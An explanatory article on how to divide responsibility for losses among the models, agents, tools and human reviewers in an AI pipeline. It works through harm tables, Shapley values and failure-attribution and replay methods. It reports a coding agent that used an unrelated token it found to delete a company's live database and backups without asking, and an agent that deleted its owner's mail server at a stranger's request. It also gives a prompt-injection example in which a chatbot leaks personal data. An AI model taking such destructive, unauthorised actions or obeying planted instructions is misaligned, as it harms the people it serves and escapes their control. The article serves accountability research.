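# Dividing responsibility for harm among the parts of an AI pipeline

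## The problem and a worked case

An AI pipeline is a system of components that pass work to one another: language models, agents (models that plan and carry out actions over many steps), the tools those agents call, and the people who review the results. Companies use pipelines to pay invoices, change software and answer customers. When a pipeline causes a loss, someone has to decide what share of the responsibility to assign to each component, or to the firm behind it. A party is anyone or anything that can be assigned a share.

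Responsibility is easy to assign when one component fails and the rest work, but hard to divide when the loss comes from a combination of failures. For example, a lookup tool might pass on a stale record and the next agent might skip its check, sending money to the wrong account. The stale record would have done no damage if the agent had checked it, and skipping the check would have done little damage if the record had been right. Inspecting the tool alone can't show how much of the loss to attribute to it, because its error alone would have caused none.

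Lawyers face the same difficulty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from the developer who trains a model, through the deployers who adapt it and the user who uses it, to the recipient who bears the result. Nobody in the chain fully understands the system. Some risks arise only from interactions between different members' technologies, and these stay hidden until the user runs the complete system.

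### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

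The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, without knowing that it could also delete live data. The agent deleted the volume with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider, which required no confirmation. This also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups.

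Railway's account overlaps a good deal with Crane's but differs on the tokens. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours while its API carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API, and it recovered the data. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that online commenters mostly blamed Crane.

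Together, the accounts suggest that PocketOS would have avoided most of the loss if the agent had stopped to ask, the token had been limited to domains, or deletion had been delayed. Cursor, PocketOS and Railway can therefore each truthfully say that the loss also required someone else's mistake, but this doesn't help determine each one's share of responsibility.

### Cause, blame and payment

People who argue over who was responsible for an event like this often mean different things by "responsible". Some mean causal contribution, which is how much of the harm came about because a party acted as it did. Others mean culpability, which depends on how badly the party behaved given what it knew and could have done. Still others mean liability, which is what a court or a contract makes someone pay.

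An agent's causal contribution to a harm can differ from its culpability. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) imagine two autonomous vehicles approaching a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib's method gives the first vehicle a share of 0.64 and the second 0.24. Neither vehicle receives the remaining 0.12, the chance (0.2 × 0.6) that they would have collided even if both had braked. Although both vehicles did the same thing, the first gets the larger share because its brakes were better, so braking would have done more to prevent the crash. Many people would blame the two equally, and Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility.

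Conversely, a reviewer who approves a batch of payments without reading them has behaved badly, even if every payment was correct and the approval caused no harm.

Legal scholars also separate cause from blame. *How to share joint liability* treats causation and degree of misconduct as separate bases for dividing a loss. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, find the same two steps in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, which divides liability first by causation and then by responsibility. Who pays is a further question, because software has no money, a contract may cap what a supplier owes, and an employer often pays for an employee's mistake.

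*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test in which an agent deleted its owner's mail server at the request of someone who was not its owner. The paper lists five parties who might be at fault: the requester, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the framework developers who allowed unrestricted commands, and the model provider. It leaves the question open and notes that psychology, philosophy and law would approach it differently.

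### What a division is for

How responsibility should be divided depends on what the division is for. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes responses to harm in AI supply chains by whether they stop the harm, correct it, compensate for it, or prevent it. Dividing responsibility for each of these purposes requires different numbers.

An engineer repairing a pipeline wants to know which change would prevent the next loss at the lowest cost, and doesn't need the shares of responsibility to add up to any particular total. A victim cares mainly about the shares, because they won't be fully compensated if the shares add up to less than the loss or fall on a party that can't pay.

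Firms that contract with one another need a rule they can set before any loss occurs and later compute from records both sides accept. Developers training a team of agents need to score each agent repeatedly, and those scores may be negative. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) proposes such a score for agents built on language models. An agent that only duplicates another agent's work gets almost no credit, and one that worsens the team's performance gets a negative score. The scheme divides credit this way only when the team has succeeded.

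### The case

Suppose a company pays its suppliers through a pipeline with three parts. A retrieval tool, T, looks up each supplier's bank details. A payment agent, A, is supposed to compare every invoice with the ledger of past payments and confirm the account with the supplier before it prepares a payment. A human reviewer, H, reads and approves each batch of payments. T returns outdated bank details, A skips its check, H approves the batch without reading it, and the company loses $120,000.

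The sequence is plausible. Amazon's retail site had a run of outages in March 2026, and the company said that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have, but still described the cause as "unrelated to AI". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before the meeting the document was meant for.

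In the invented case, the loss is four payments to two suppliers. A haulage firm billed twice for two jobs and has since gone out of business. A parts supplier abandoned its old bank account after a fraudster took control of it. None of the money will be recovered. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Payment | Loss | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Haulage firm, repeat bill under a new invoice number | 12 | A's check against the ledger |
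| Haulage firm, same invoice twice in one batch | 36 | A's check, or H reading the batch |
| Parts supplier, small order, to the old account | 18 | A's check, or current details from T |
| Parts supplier, large order, to the old account | 54 | A's check, current details from T, or H reading the batch |

H could have caught the large order but not the small one because the approval screen shows account numbers only for payments above 50.

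Dividing the loss requires knowing how much harm other combinations of faults would have caused. Here a fault is any departure from a party's reference behaviour, whether or not the party is to blame. The reference behaviour is what the comparison assumes the party would otherwise have done: T returns current details, A checks, and H reads. A harm table lists, for every subset of the parties, the harm if those parties acted as they did and all the others followed their reference behaviour. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, uses the same construction, with some agents following their learned policies and the rest following a baseline.

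| Parties at fault | Harm | Why |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Every safeguard works |
| T | 0 | A confirms the account and finds the new one |
| A | 12 | H spots the invoice that appears twice, but not the renumbered one |
| H | 0 | A has already removed the bad payments |
| T and A | 30 | The renumbered bill and the small order get past H |
| T and H | 0 | A stops all four payments |
| A and H | 48 | Both repeat bills go out, and the parts supplier gets its money |
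| T, A and H | 120 | All four payments are lost |

Only the last row happened. The other seven describe afternoons that did not occur, and somebody has to estimate them.

### Interaction terms

The table mixes harms together: the 48 for A and H, for instance, includes the 12 that A would have caused with H reading every line. Interaction terms separate them. The interaction term of a set of parties is the part of the harm that appears only when all of them are at fault. Game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gives the recipe: start from the harm for the set and subtract the interaction terms of all the smaller sets inside it. Writing v for an entry in the harm table and d for an interaction term,

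d(S) = v(S) − the sum of d(R) over every smaller set R inside S.

For the payment case, the single parties come first:

- d(T) = 0, d(A) = 12, d(H) = 0
- d(TA) = 30 − 0 − 12 = 18
- d(TH) = 0 − 0 − 0 = 0
- d(AH) = 48 − 12 − 0 = 36
- d(TAH) = 120 − 12 − 18 − 36 = 54

The nonzero terms are 12, 18, 36 and 54, which add up to 120. They match the four payments because each payment went astray through a particular set of faults, every one of which was necessary.

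Only 12 of the 120, a tenth of the loss, belongs to one party alone. Even that 12 arose only because a haulage firm billed twice, and the case does not list the firm as a party. The other 108 belongs to combinations of parties, and the harm table doesn't show how to divide it. For example, T and A produced 18 between them, and correcting either party's fault would remove all 18. Any division of the 18 therefore has to rest on a principle from outside the table.

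The shares depend heavily on that principle. If the only constraint is that each combination's interaction term be divided among its members, in any proportions, then T's share could be anything from 0 to 72, because T belongs to the combinations worth 18 and 54. H's share could be anything from 0 to 90, and A's from 12 to 120. Splitting every term equally among its members gives the Shapley value, which is one of several possible rules.

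### Harm that needs both faults, and harm that needs only one

The payment case has no negative interaction terms, but other cases do. Two examples, each with two parties and a loss of 100, show the difference. In the first, one agent drafts a payment on a forged invoice, and a second agent assigned to vet payments lets it through. In the second, two agents working separately post the same confidential customer file on a public site, and either post alone would have caused the full loss.

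| | First party only | Second party only | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Leaked file | 100 | 100 | 100 | −100 |

The forged invoice is a joint-necessity harm, meaning that it requires both faults. A party's last-in charge is the harm that would have been avoided if that party alone had followed its reference behaviour. Either agent could have prevented the whole loss of 100 this way, so each is charged 100 and the charges total 200.

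Either agent alone was enough to cause the file leak, so the same charge gives zero for both, because the file would have become public even if one of them had not acted. The two single-party entries count the same 100 twice, and the interaction term of −100 corrects for this.

The leaked file is a case of what lawyers call overdetermined causation. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) sort such cases by how much each wrongdoer adds to the harm done by the whole group. A common way to handle them, which Mu and Najib adapt for agents, is to ask whether a party is a necessary element of some sufficient set, meaning a group whose actions guarantee the harm but would no longer guarantee it without that party. Each leaking agent passes as a group of one, so the test identifies both as causes, but it doesn't measure how responsible each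 one is.

In the payment case, every interaction term is zero or positive. *Some game theoretic marketing attribution models* (2020) notes that such a table is always convex, meaning that a party adds at least as much when more of the others have already joined. For example, H's fault adds nothing by itself, 36 once A has failed, and 90 once T and A have both failed.

Real pipelines can contain both patterns. Suppose the company installs a second lookup tool, and A replaces the bank account on file only if both tools report the new one. If both tools are out of date, either fault alone keeps the old account on file, but the money goes there only if A also skips its check. T's last-in charge then drops from 72 to zero, even though T has behaved exactly as before and the company has lost the same 120.

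## Choosing the parties, the harm measure and the reference behaviour

The harm table for the payment case depends on three choices made without justification. The parties include T, A and H but not the haulage firm that billed twice. The table compares A with an agent that checks every invoice, rather than with a typical agent, and it counts only money that the company will never get back. Each choice affects the shares before any rule for dividing the loss is applied.

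### Who counts as a party

Even a simple AI product involves many firms. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, lists eight kinds of participant: model providers, the services that run the models, platform providers, agent-framework providers, application developers, data providers, governance teams and users. It holds that every component should have exactly one accountable party. In one example, an attacker plants instructions in the text a customer chatbot reads, and the chatbot reveals personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks, the platform provider for keeping customers' systems apart, the application developer for access controls, and the deploying company for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. The framework assigns these duties but does not quantify each party's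 share of responsibility.

The eight parties do not include the attacker. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats the outside attacker as the proximate (most direct) cause in such cases, but still holds the operator's account responsible for the session.

Leaving a party off the list doesn't remove its part of the loss. The table below shows the payment case under four lists of parties, with each interaction term split equally among its members.

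| Parties listed | T | A | H | Added party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, A and H | 27 | 57 | 36 | – |
| A and H only | – | 75 | 45 | – |
| T, A, H and the haulage firm | 27 | 45 | 30 | 18 |
| T, A, H and the fraudster | 19.5 | 49.5 | 31.5 | 19.5 |

Leaving T out treats its outdated records as a fixed background condition and shifts its share of 27 to A and H. If the haulage firm is added, with billing each job once as its reference behaviour, no part of the loss is due to A alone any more. Adding the fraudster lowers everyone else's share, though the company will probably never collect the fraudster's 19.5.

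The shares also depend on how finely the list divides a component. Suppose A skipped its check because of two faults, a flaw in the model and a vague instruction from the deployer, and either one alone would have been harmless. If the model developer and the deployer are listed separately, they carry 37.5 each, or 75 together, compared with 57 for A as a single party. T and H both carry less as a result, so they have a reason to prefer the separate listing.

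*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measured the effect of an incomplete list in a simulation where agents resolve payment problems while messages between the financial systems arrive late, twice or never. Sharma planted known causes in 545 episodes, and in 365 of them the cause was a faulty message. A method that could vary only the agent's own steps attributed the loss to the agent in all 365, a total of $114,383.40 that the agent had not caused. In one episode, the agent never learned that a customer's payment had settled, and the merchant lost $28. The method attributed this loss to the agent's failure to ship the goods at the start, when it had no evidence of payment. Sharma's agents are fixed programs rather than language models, and the dollar figure depends on how the simulation generates faults, but a method with no variable for messages cannot attribute a loss to them, whatever kind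 of agent is used.

The developer is probably the easiest party to forget, because it is furthest from the incident. But when participants in the experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) rated each party as a cause of a harm, the developer had the highest average rating, at 70.9, compared with 63.9 for the AI and 62.0 for the human user.

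### What each party is compared with

*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) uses two polluting firms to show how much the reference behaviour matters. Due care allows each firm to emit 10 units. Firm A emits 15 and firm B emits 25, and the monetary harm equals the square of total emissions.

| | B emits 25 | B emits 10 (due care) | B emits 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
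| A emits 15 | 1,600 | 625 | 225 |
| A emits 10 (due care) | 1,225 | 400 | 100 |
| A emits 0 | 625 | 100 | 0 |

If A had taken due care, the harm would have been 1,225, so A's charge is 1,600 − 1,225 = 375. If A had not operated at all, the harm would have been 625, so its charge is 1,600 − 625 = 975. The same comparisons for B give charges of 975 and 1,375. A's share of the two firms' combined charges is therefore 28% when the reference behaviour is due care and 41% when it is absence. The choice of reference also changes the amount to divide, because 400 of the harm would have occurred even if both firms had been careful.

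Courts mostly compare what happened with what would have happened under due care. The Restatement (Third) gives the example of Ken, who hits a pedestrian while driving at 57 miles per hour where the limit is 50. Ken is liable for speeding only if, at 50, he would have missed her or hurt her less. It makes no difference that she would have been safe if he had stayed at home. Lando and Schweizer also discuss a cricket ground whose wall should be ten feet high but is only nine. If a ball leaves the ground more than ten feet up, the missing foot of wall did not cause the damage, although playing cricket there did. They add that when nobody can establish what due care would have achieved, a court may instead compare with what would have happened without the activity.

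Absence is hard to define in a pipeline. If H's absence means that batches go out unread, the loss is still 120 and H's charge is zero. If it means that nothing can leave without approval, every payment stops and H's charge is the full 120. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Agents that Matter* when they removed agents from teams of language models. Removing a coordinator can halt the whole team, so the coordinator looks vital however well or badly it worked. In a planning task with a coordinator, removing agents concentrated the measured importance on a few of them (0.58 on a scale where 1 means evenly spread). Replacing each agent's model with a different one spread the importance almost evenly (0.93).

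At the other extreme, the reference can be the best possible behaviour. Mu and Najib assume that everyone outside the group under examination acts to make the bad outcome as unlikely as possible, so their method charged neither vehicle at the snowy junction for the unavoidable 0.12. The polluting firms would minimise harm by emitting nothing, so this reference gives them the same charges as absence does. Due care also takes account of the cost of precautions. Lando and Schweizer define it as the behaviour that minimises the sum of that cost and the harm. An agent that telephoned the supplier three times before each payment might lose less money, but few companies would consider the extra calls worth their cost.

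Engineers sometimes compare an agent's action with what the same agent would usually do, which is a much weaker reference. The method in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step of a recorded run from the same agent, runs the rest forward and counts how often the bad outcome returns. This helps to find the step where the run went wrong, but it understates the responsibility of an agent that is usually careless. If A skips its check nine times in ten, resampling that step saves the company 120 only one time in ten, or 12 on average. Replacing A with an agent that always checks would save the full 120.

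The analysis also needs a reference behaviour for parties that never had the chance to act. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) gives a railway example in which one switch sends a train to a second switch, which sends it onto an unfinished line. The first switch could have sent the train to a third, which also had a safe exit and a dangerous one. If the analysis assumes that the third switch would have chosen the safe exit, the first two switches share responsibility equally. If it assumes that the third switch would have chosen the dangerous exit, the first switch's share is 1/6, the second's is 2/3 and the third's is 1/6, even though the train never reached the third switch.

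Many disputes over whether anyone was harmed are disputes over which reference behaviour to compare the outcome with. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do on average, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the system's reading with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a default level of wellbeing and leave the default open, so that the two sides can at least see what they disagree about. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) likewise requires anyone asking whether an action was harmful to name a default action, which can be something other than doing nothing.

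Comparing candidate defaults two at a time may not settle which one to use. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three tuberculosis treatments where B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. They prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a circle like this.

### Injury or net value

A fault can prevent one harm while causing another. Lando and Schweizer imagine a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug and a nurse who fails to give it. The drug would have killed the patient, so the nurse's mistake saves a life, but the patient goes untreated and gets worse. Lando and Schweizer value the life at 10 and the lost health at 1.

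| | Nurse gives the drug | Nurse fails to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes the right drug | 0 | 1 |
| Doctor prescribes the wrong drug | 10 | 1 |

If harm means the injury that actually happened, the nurse is responsible for all of it, because the patient would have gone untreated whatever the doctor prescribed.

If harm means net value lost, the answer reverses. The doctor's fault adds 10 to the loss when the nurse is careful and nothing when the nurse is not, an average of 5. The nurse's fault adds 1 when the doctor is careful and reduces the loss by 9 when the doctor is not, an average of −4. The two averages sum to the actual loss of 1. Since the nurse can't owe a negative amount and the patient lost only 1, Lando and Schweizer would have the doctor pay 1 and the nurse nothing.

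Net value seems the better measure of what each person's conduct did. Lando and Schweizer prefer it in principle, but warn that subtracting benefits can weaken the incentive to take care. They report that American courts mostly subtract a benefit only when it concerns the same interest as the harm. For example, courts don't reduce damages for pain when the accident also raised the victim's earning capacity.

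Faults can offset each other in pipelines too. One agent Sharma tested ships goods at the first sign of payment. Messaging faults reduced its losses overall, because a missing message sometimes stopped it from shipping an order that the customer never paid for. A harm measure that counts only injuries would miss this reduction.

Analysts also have to choose which kind of harm to measure. Lu and colleagues tested a team of medical agents on diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning, and the ranking of the agents almost reversed between the two. Replacing the model behind the specialist agent slightly lowered accuracy but improved the ethics score more than any other replacement.

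### What happened, or what a party could have expected

The harm table shows the harm that the faults caused on one afternoon, and that harm may have surprised everyone involved. A division of responsibility can instead use the harm that the parties had reason to expect.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, take this approach. They start from an epistemic state, which is a set of beliefs about how the world might work with a probability attached to each possibility. They then ask how far a group could have lowered the probability of the bad outcome by coordinating, and reduce the blame if coordinating would have been costly:

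blame = (fall in probability) × (N − extra cost) / N

N sets how much weight cost gets as an excuse, and the group's blame is the highest value that any feasible alternative gives.

Assigning blame to the group first avoids a problem with judging individuals separately. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and so believes that holding back would change nothing. Judging them one at a time would therefore blame nobody, even though the group is very much to blame unless coordinating was close to impossible. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value.

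Their example is a committee of seven that needs four yes votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, so the bill fails. In the first row below, a member who voted no had believed that each colleague was 60% likely to vote yes. She had also believed that members could lobby, and that each one who did would add a cost of 100 and make every colleague five percentage points more likely to vote yes. Changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000.

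| Member | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no, as described | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Same, but changing her vote would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Same as the first, but thought colleagues only 40% likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Same as the first, but voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The member who voted yes still gets some blame because she could have lobbied the others. The blame in the right-hand column doesn't add up to a group total because each row uses a different member's beliefs or costs. To get shares that do, someone has to choose one set of beliefs and judge everyone by it.

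A party's own beliefs are a poor standard when the party should have known better. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a drunk driver who sincerely thinks it is safe to drive. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes an objective standard for what each party in an agent system should have known, so that a firm cannot escape responsibility by doing little testing and documentation.

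*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) distinguishes forward from backward responsibility. Forward responsibility depends on who could have guaranteed a good outcome before anything happened. Backward responsibility concerns one actual course of events. Its strategic version counts only what parties knew they could prevent, while its causal version ignores what they knew. For example, if ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle, nobody knows which, holds a live bullet, each marksman's forward and strategic responsibility is 1/10. Causal responsibility falls entirely on the marksman who had the bullet.

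These measures treat the outcome as something that either happens or doesn't, so its wording affects how responsibility is divided. In the payment case, A has all the forward responsibility for the company losing any money, because A's check stops all four bad payments, while T and H together cannot stop the renumbered bill. A, T and H each have a third of the forward responsibility for losing the large order, because any one of them could have prevented it.

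### What to write down before measuring

After a loss, each party can work out which reference behaviour suits it best and usually find a reasonable argument for it. The table below shows the payment case with one reference behaviour changed at a time and the interaction terms again split equally.

| Reference behaviour | T | A | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original case | 27 | 57 | 36 |
| T need only update its records weekly, and the parts supplier changed accounts three days earlier | 0 | 75 | 45 |
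| A need only check the ledger, not confirm accounts | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| H must also look up the account numbers that the screen hides | 24 | 54 | 42 |

None of these standards is absurd, and A's share ranges from 30 to 75. The firms should therefore agree on the following before the pipeline handles its first payment:

- the parties, including which firms stand behind each component, and which outsiders count as background;
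- each party's reference behaviour, in terms that someone can later check against a log ("confirms the account with the supplier", not "acts reasonably");
- what the pipeline does when a component is missing, if any comparison uses absence;
- which losses count, and whether benefits from the same fault reduce them;
- whether to judge by the actual result or by what a party should have expected, and on what information.

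Dividing responsibility also requires a rule for missing evidence. Under the Restatement (Third), once a victim proves that a defendant's negligence caused part of the damage, the defendant has to produce the evidence for dividing it. A defendant who doesn't is treated as having caused all of it. A similar clause in a pipeline contract would give every supplier a reason to keep its logs.

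## Measuring what each combination of faults would have caused

Once the firms have agreed on the parties, the losses that count and the reference behaviour, an investigator has to estimate the harm for the seven rows of the harm table whose combinations of faults did not occur. The investigator can read the log and judge what would have happened, which takes far less work, or run the pipeline again with some of the faults corrected.

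### Reading the log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 teams of language-model agents. Three experts spent 84 hours in all identifying the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. When language models tried to identify the same agents and steps from the logs, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Finding the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may act many times in one run, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

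Later researchers have used this collection, Who&When, to compare their methods, and the 2025 figures are now out of date. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how an error spreads from step to step before assigning blame. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, check whether agents correctly use each other's output. In one of their examples, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the wrong answer back to its source would lead to the program, which had made no mistake.

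| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When, one hand-built team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When, automatically built teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When, one hand-built team | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When, automatically built teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
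| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Hand-built team with planted errors | 84.0% | 80.9% |

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar overall figures, 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step, after cutting the log down to the most suspicious parts.

The researchers inserted the errors themselves in the last row of the table, where the result looks much better than in the others. The hand-built team uses the same design, Magentic-One, in all three rows where it appears, and Guo and colleagues found the right step in 31.0% of its natural failures. Someone investigating a real loss should probably expect a success rate closer to 31.0% than to the figure in the last row.

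High scores can also come from the way a benchmark is built. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined runs from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In two groups of runs, someone who always blamed the last step without reading anything would have been right 88% and 96% of the time.

Still, reading logs is cheap enough to be a sensible first pass. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 in model fees for all 1,228 failures they examined. An investigator can use a similar method to decide which steps to replay.

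### Why one decisive error is not enough

Even a perfect score on these tests would not be enough to fill in the harm table, because each test requires identifying only one error. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest.

The large order to the parts supplier cost 54. T, A or H could each have stopped it, so all three errors are decisive, and T gets the label because it acted first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later component had the job of catching a mistake and failed to, the blame falls on that component, because the run could still have recovered until then. Under that rule, the blame falls on H. Both rules are reasonable ways to choose one culprit, but they give different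 answers, and a reader who saw only one of the labels would not learn that two other parties could have prevented the loss.

In the leaked-file example, neither error is decisive, because correcting only one leaves the file online. When several errors cause a failure that no single correction would fix, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. For the leaked file, the two errors tie at zero. Naming only the most useful correction would also leave out most of what matters in the payment case as a whole. Correcting T would save 72, correcting H 90 and correcting A 120, but only A would be named.

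Sharma, whose simulated payment agents appeared in the previous section, measured how often this happens. In 27.8% of the episodes where faulty messages affected the loss, the savings from repairing each message separately did not add up to the saving from repairing all of them. In 5.6%, repairing any one message made no difference, but repairing all of them did. These rates apply only to the simulation. But when Sharma planted two faults that were each enough to cause the loss, testing one repair at a time failed in all 70 episodes. It would fail in any system with two such faults, because the unrepaired fault would still cause the loss.

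### Replaying the episode

The alternative is to run the pipeline again and see what happens. For each row of the harm table, the investigator does the following:

1. Restore the pipeline to its state just before the first fault to be corrected, including its files, its databases and the messages each agent had received.
2. Replace the action of each party that the row lists as careful with its reference behaviour.
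3. Let the rest of the pipeline continue with the same models and settings, making its random choices as it normally would.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the losses with those from replays in which every fault stays in place.

For the row where only T and A are at fault, for example, the investigator corrects H and leaves T and A unchanged. H is easy to script here because the faulty version approves everything and the reference version rejects what someone reading the screen would have noticed.

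Leaving a fault in place takes more thought than correcting one. Suppose the investigator corrects T but makes A repeat its recorded output. That output includes a payment to the old account, so the money goes there again and correcting T seems to prevent none of the loss. The replay should preserve A's failure to check but let A use the new bank details. The loss in this row is then 48, rather than the 120 that results from repeating A's recorded output. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the general point that deciding which agents to keep or remove does not fully define what is being attributed. Firms that write down each party's reference behaviour should therefore also write down what counts as repeating its fault.

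*Causal Agent Replay* offers five ways to change a step. The investigator can resample the agent's action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step on. Resampling an action also changes all the later steps, so a harmless early step can look important because resampling it gives the agent another chance at the step that mattered. The paper's remedy is to find the last step at which resampling still makes a detectable difference.

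Finding that step still doesn't divide responsibility for a joint harm. If a failure needs two bad steps, redrawing them one at a time counts it twice, as with the forged invoice, while redrawing both together can make each look almost irrelevant. *Causal Agent Replay* handles this with the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over all the orders in which the bad steps could be added. In the paper's test, an artificial three-step run failed only when two particular steps both went wrong. Those two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received about zero. The three values totaled 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. This is a good check on the arithmetic, but the test used a simple mathematical model, and the paper's demonstrations with agents used imitation tools that could not do any damage.

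*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applied replay to a more realistic task. Its agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, issuing refunds, cancelling orders and correcting stock records. The researchers selected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and asked 13 models to choose one step in each and a replacement action for it. Their software rebuilt the run up to that step and checked that every earlier result matched the original byte for byte. The original agent then continued from the replacement action five times.

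They also ran five continuations from the agent's own original action, which they call a placebo, and subtracted the placebo's success rate from the replacement's. The subtraction is necessary because agents sometimes recover by luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The best model, Grok 4.7, improved on the placebo by 51.3 percentage points, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. In one run, a model replaced a refund and all five continuations failed, while three of the five placebo continuations succeeded. The correction therefore seems to have made things worse, but without the placebo it would have appeared to have no effect.

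The payment case also requires comparing replays with other replays. Suppose the investigator replays the pipeline with all three faults in place and the average loss is 90. The company's actual loss was 120, so 30 of that was bad luck. If the investigator corrected A and compared the result with 120, A's charge would include the bad luck. Comparing the result with 90 avoids this, but it leaves 30 that isn't covered by the table, and the contract should specify who pays it.

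*ReplayRCA* also gives a reason not to rely on labels. GPT-6 Astra ranked first when Canale and Soulis scored each model by how often it chose the same step as most of the others, but eighth when they scored the models by actual repairs.

Their results also give reason for caution when a company has only one run to examine, as it does when dividing responsibility for a single loss. When they had one model, GPT-6 Luna, diagnose all 62 runs a second time, its average score changed by only 3.5 points. But it chose a different step in about a quarter of the runs, and the measured repair for an individual run changed by 21 points on average.

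### Checking that the replay matches

Replay can give a wrong answer if the restored pipeline differs from the original in a way that nobody noticed. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that several groups now replay agents from a saved or rebuilt state, but that none of them reports how often the restored run matches the original. They propose a reporting standard under which anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should rerun the agent with that part changed and publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs.

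Their own experiment shows that restored copies can pass a careful check and still behave differently from the original run. They saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and used a hash (a short code computed from the data) to confirm that each restored copy matched the saved state. Five copies restored from the same state always behaved the same way as each other, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

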